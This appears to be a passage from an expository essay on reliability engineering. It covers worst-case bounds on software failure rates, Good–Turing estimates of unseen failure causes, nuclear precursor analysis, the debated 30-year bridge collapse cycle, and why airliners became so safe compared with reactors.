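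Both systems have the same total failure rate, so the owner can't tell from the first failure which kind of system it came from. But repairing the fault removes all of the first system's risk and only 0.1% of the second's. To halve the second system's risk, engineers would have to find and repair 500 faults, which would take nearly 700,000 hours of operation.

Real systems have a mixture of large and small faults, but there is a limit to how bad the mixture can be. A fault that causes λ failures an hour has a probability of e^(−λt) of staying hidden for t hours. Its average contribution to the remaining failure rate is therefore λe^(−λt). This is largest when λ = 1/t, because engineers have probably already found a more active fault, and a less active one adds little risk. The largest value is 1/(et), where e is about 2.718. So if a system started with N faults, its expected failure rate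 after t hours is at most

N/(et)

*Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 2003) builds on this result. For a system with 1,000 faults, the limit on the failure rate after a million hours is 1,000/(2.718 × 1,000,000), or about 1 failure in 2,700 hours. The system with a thousand equal faults would reach exactly this limit at that time, after more than 600 repairs.

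The limit is useful because it does not require knowing how active each fault is. It does require an estimate of the number of faults, and it holds only if people keep using the system in the same way and each repair removes its fault without affecting the others. Under those conditions, the limit eventually falls faster than Duane's line if β is below 1. If a system stays on Duane's line for a very long time, either repairs are failing or new faults are entering the system.

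### Faults that almost never cause trouble

In 1984, Ed Adams of IBM published the best-known evidence on how much software faults differ in how often they cause failures. Hatton reports that about 2% of the faults in IBM's software caused most of the failures people observed, while about a third almost never caused any. The data are old, but Jones (2020) notes in *What do we know about software reliability?* that they are among the few that include how much people used the software. IBM had those figures because it charged customers for machine time.

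The structure of a program helps explain the pattern. Programs contain branches, where the computer runs one piece of code or another depending on the input. If a piece of code lies behind ten branches and the computer goes toward it half the time at each one, that code runs on only 1 input in 1,024, so a fault there can stay hidden for a long time. Bishop and Bloomfield tested this idea on a European Space Agency program of more than 10,000 lines and found that the failure rates of its known faults were spread over several orders of magnitude, roughly as they expected.

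Repairing a rare fault may not be worth the risk. Hatton cites Adams's finding that one in seven corrections was itself faulty. Suppose a fault causes a failure once in a million hours, and a repair has a 1 in 7 chance of introducing a new fault. If the new fault would cause failures more often than once in about 143,000 hours, the repair increases the expected failure rate. This is a good argument for leaving some harmless-looking bugs in office software, but a much weaker one for leaving them in a reactor's shutdown system, where a single failure could be disastrous.

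### Estimating how many failures will be new

After enough failures, an engineer can estimate the chance that the next one will be of a kind nobody has seen. The **Good–Turing estimate** of this chance is the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the total number of failures. The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing.

Suppose a depot company has recorded 40 failures of its tank equipment, and 12 of them had causes that appear only once in the records. The estimated chance that the next failure will have a cause not yet recorded is 12/40, or 0.3. The reasoning is that if one of the 40 failures were picked at random, there would be a 0.3 chance that its cause did not appear among the other 39. Someone who had seen only those 39 would not have known of that cause.

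If the company has four failures a year, it should expect about one of them to be a new kind. The estimate is rough because it is based on only 40 failures. It also depends on how finely the engineers divide the causes, since they might count "switch jammed" as one kind of failure or five.

The method also assumes that the causes of past failures remain. If engineers remove every cause the first time it appears, each kind of failure in the records will have happened only once, and the estimate will be 1. That estimate is reasonable, since any further failure would be new, but it doesn't show how soon the next failure will happen.

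The formula also leaves out the severity of the next new failure, which could be a dripping valve or an explosion. Even a company with a very low estimate might therefore have most of its risk in causes it has never seen.

### Learning from the accidents that stopped short

Engineers also study precursors, incidents that could have become disasters, so they can learn without waiting for one to happen. In **precursor analysis**, they enter an incident into a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) and calculate the probability that it would have led to an accident.

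In the fuel tank example, suppose the gauge sticks, the first cut-off fails and the second one stops the flow. The tank was one failure away from overflowing. If the cut-offs are independent, the probability that the second would also have failed is 0.01. If 10% of their failures are shared, the probability rises to about 0.11. An owner who assumes independence would therefore judge the incident about ten times less risky than an owner who accounts for shared failures.

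The NRC started its precursor programme in 1979, after the panel that reviewed the Reactor Safety Study recommended such work. One of its worst cases came from Davis-Besse, the plant where the precursor of the Three Mile Island accident had occurred. In 2002 workers there found that leaking boric acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin lining to hold in the pressure. NRC analysts put the chance of core damage at about 6 in 1,000.

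Ayoub, Kröger and Sornette (2022), in *Generic and adaptive probabilistic safety assessment models*, used past incidents to improve PRA models. Some of the hundreds of nuclear precursors they had collected involved causes that PRAs usually leave out. A bad procedure or a poor safety culture, for example, can affect several safety systems at once and sometimes the whole plant. The researchers added these failures, along with harmful operator actions and mistakes during testing, to simplified models of the two main reactor types. They also made the models general enough to compare incidents at different plants, which is difficult when every owner has a different PRA.

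Precursor analysis can therefore catch an unforeseen cause before it does serious harm, provided the cause first produces a smaller incident and somebody takes it seriously. The flood at Le Blayais met the first condition. But a PRA score can be falsely reassuring if the model leaves out the way the incident could have become worse. Precursor analysis also cannot catch a cause that leads straight to an accident, because there is no earlier incident to analyze.

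### When success encourages a longer bridge

A repaired system can become unsafe again when people change it. In 1977 the engineers Paul Sibly and A. C. Walker published a study showing how even a successful design can become dangerous as engineers extend it. Brady reports in *The 30 year failure cycle* that they examined 143 structural accidents and found that several famous bridge collapses followed the same pattern, in which an effect that hardly mattered in early bridges of a type became decisive in larger or more slender ones.

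| Year | Bridge | Effect that became decisive | Years since the previous collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1847 | Dee, Britain | Cast-iron beams buckled sideways | – |
| 1879 | Tay, Britain | Wind | 32 |
| 1907 | Quebec, Canada | Compressed members buckled | 28 |
| 1940 | Tacoma Narrows, United States | The deck moved in the wind | 33 |
| 1970 | Milford Haven, Britain, and West Gate, Australia | Small irregularities and stresses from welding made steel plates buckle | 30 |

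The inspector who passed the Dee Bridge disliked its design. According to Henry Petroski, an engineer at Duke University writing in American Scientist (2004), the inspector practically admitted that he approved it because so many similar bridges seemed to be working. But those bridges were shorter, so their success was weak evidence that this one was safe.

The Tacoma Narrows collapse shows how engineers can come to overlook a known failure mode. In the 1850s John Roebling, who later designed the Brooklyn Bridge, knew that wind could destroy a suspension bridge, and he added stiffening trusses and extra cables to hold the deck steady. These worked so well that later designers stopped worrying about wind and gradually left them out. The deck at Tacoma Narrows weighed less than 6,000 pounds per foot, compared with 31,000 for the George Washington Bridge in New York. Other slender bridges had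 already started to sway before Tacoma Narrows fell in a wind of 42 miles an hour.

### Testing the 30-year pattern

The collapses came at strikingly even intervals of 28 to 33 years. Sibly and Walker suggested that a generation might be just long enough for engineers to forget why a design had worked, but they offered the timing as a point for discussion, not a serious finding.

The pattern pointed to another major failure around 2000. In 1993, Petroski predicted that it would probably involve a cable-stayed bridge, whose deck hangs from cables running straight to its towers. Engineers were making these bridges much longer, and the cables of several had begun to vibrate unexpectedly.

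No cable-stayed bridge collapsed at the predicted time. Instead, two new footbridges swayed alarmingly, the Passerelle Solferino in Paris in 1999 and the Millennium Bridge in London in 2000. Their designers had allowed for the downward force of people's steps but neglected the small sideways push, which proved decisive. When the decks began to move, people fell into step to keep their balance, and the swaying grew. Petroski suggested in *Modern Steel Construction* (2006), a magazine of the American Institute of Steel Construction, that the closure of the London bridge could count as the predicted failure.

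But Petroski had predicted the failure of a different type of bridge, and neither footbridge collapsed. Brady notes that Petroski did not count the 2007 collapse of a motorway bridge in Minneapolis, which killed 13 people, because the cause was undersized steel plates rather than a new kind of behaviour. The Morandi Bridge in Genoa, whose collapse in 2018 killed 43 people, did hang from stays, but it was 51 years old and its stays had corroded.

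People who choose afterwards which failures count can probably find one near any date. Engineers Ireland's *Why do bridges fail* describes a study of 503 bridge failures in the United States, in which the average age at failure was 52.5 years. Most of these bridges were clearly not the latest and most daring designs.

The 30-year timetable has therefore failed its one real test. Petroski expects another around 2030, but it will be fair only if somebody writes down in advance what would count as passing. Sibly and Walker's explanation of the collapses does not depend on the dates, and it has held up much better. An engineer extending a successful design can use it by asking which effects were small enough to ignore in earlier versions.

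### A change that made the shuttle more dangerous

Changing a proven design can make it less reliable, even if the change doesn't make the design more ambitious. NASA stopped using Freon on the shuttle's foam only to comply with a federal rule, but the change raised the estimated risk of losing a crew by about 80%.

That one change cancelled about 33 flights' worth of improvement, by the rule that risk halves about every 40 flights. The earlier flights were still good evidence about the engines and computers but poor evidence about the new foam. An engineer counting a system's flights should therefore check which parts have stayed the same.

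### Why airliners are so safe

Civil aviation is the strongest reason to think that people can learn to overcome unforeseen failures. The International Air Transport Association counted seven fatal accidents in about 40.6 million airline flights in 2024, or one per 5.8 million flights. The following year was worse, with a collision over Washington in January 2025 that killed 67 people and the crash of an Air India Boeing 787 in June that killed 260.

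Flying has still become much safer over the long term. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology calculated that a passenger's chance of being killed on a flight fell from 1 in 350,000 in 1968–1977 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Better training, air traffic control and warning systems account for much of this improvement, but the aircraft themselves also fail very rarely.

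In *Rational Accidents*, Downer finds this puzzling because no test or model should be able to show in advance that an airliner is so reliable. Officially, American regulators test the parts of a new aircraft and combine the results. Downer argues that they actually rely on the service record of earlier aircraft, and that three things make this possible.

Thousands of similar aircraft fly for many hours a day, so even very rare problems eventually appear. The aviation industry investigates these problems thoroughly, sometimes searching the ocean floor for years to find wreckage. Manufacturers also change their designs slowly, so lessons from one aircraft still apply to the next. They waited until military aircraft had used computerised flight controls and new composite materials for decades before using them in airliners.

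Downer's main counterexample is Concorde, the supersonic airliner that flew from 1976 to 2003. It had new wings, new materials and a much higher cruising altitude, and only 14 entered service. It made about 50,000 flights by Downer's count and crashed once, near Paris in July 2000. If its true rate had been one crash per million flights, the chance of a crash in that many flights would have been only about 5%. One accident is weak evidence, but it suggests that Concorde was less safe than ordinary airliners.

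The Concorde crash was partly foreseeable. A burst tyre threw debris against a fuel tank, and burst tyres had already punctured Concorde tanks several times. The airlines had the warnings they needed, so the crash resulted at least as much from poor use of experience as from a lack of it.

Changing a design slowly does not guarantee safety either. The Boeing 737 MAX, a new version of a 1960s aircraft, crashed twice, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Its larger engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added software that could push the nose down because of one faulty sensor. As with the bridges, engineers had extended a successful design into conditions where its record did not reliably predict its safety.

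In January 2024, a panel blew out of another 737 MAX in flight because bolts were missing. In *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, Downer worries that such a basic mistake suggests Boeing is losing the habits that made its aircraft safe, though he warns against concluding too much from a few cases.

### Whether reactors can do the same

Nuclear engineers investigate failures too, but they have far less experience to draw on. The world's 21,000 or so reactor-years come to roughly 184 million hours. Airliners fly about that many hours in two years, if the average flight lasts a little over two hours. Nuclear engineers also can't learn as aviation did, from many crashes that each killed dozens or hundreds of people, because no country would accept a long series of meltdowns to get a better reactor.

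Reactors also vary more. They use different coolants and safety systems, and builders adapt even similar plants to the local ground and flood risk. After Chernobyl and Fukushima, nuclear experts often said that those designs had little bearing on plants elsewhere. Downer replies that if an accident at one plant is irrelevant to the others, then so are that plant's years of safe operation. The same problem affects spacecraft and anything else people build in small numbers and keep changing.

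Some historians of engineering think this kind of argument gives too much weight to philosophical doubt. Downer cites Edward Constant's remark that "most of our stuff works most of the time." That is a fair defence of engineering in general, but it doesn't help much with a system that must almost never fail, because even a small error in testing such a system could matter.

Researchers also dispute how stable airliner designs are. Rebecca Slayton and Graham Spinardi found that many aviation engineers saw the move to composite materials as a radical change. Downer replies that this only shows how conservative the industry is. The reply is too convenient, because it would let almost any innovation count in his favour. A proper test of his explanation would measure how much each new airliner differed from the last and compare that with its early accident record.

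The nuclear industry can learn about failures without a whole reactor failing. Many plants use the same kinds of pumps, valves and generators, and owners pool their failure records. Precursor analysis adds evidence from incidents that stopped short of an accident. Both sources are better at revealing faulty parts than rare interactions across a whole plant.

Countries can also build the same reactor many times. France has 32 reactors in one family, so a lesson from one is likely to apply to the rest. But a fault in a standard design can affect many plants at once. After the French operator found cracks in emergency cooling pipes in late 2021, it took about a dozen reactors out of service for checks and repairs.
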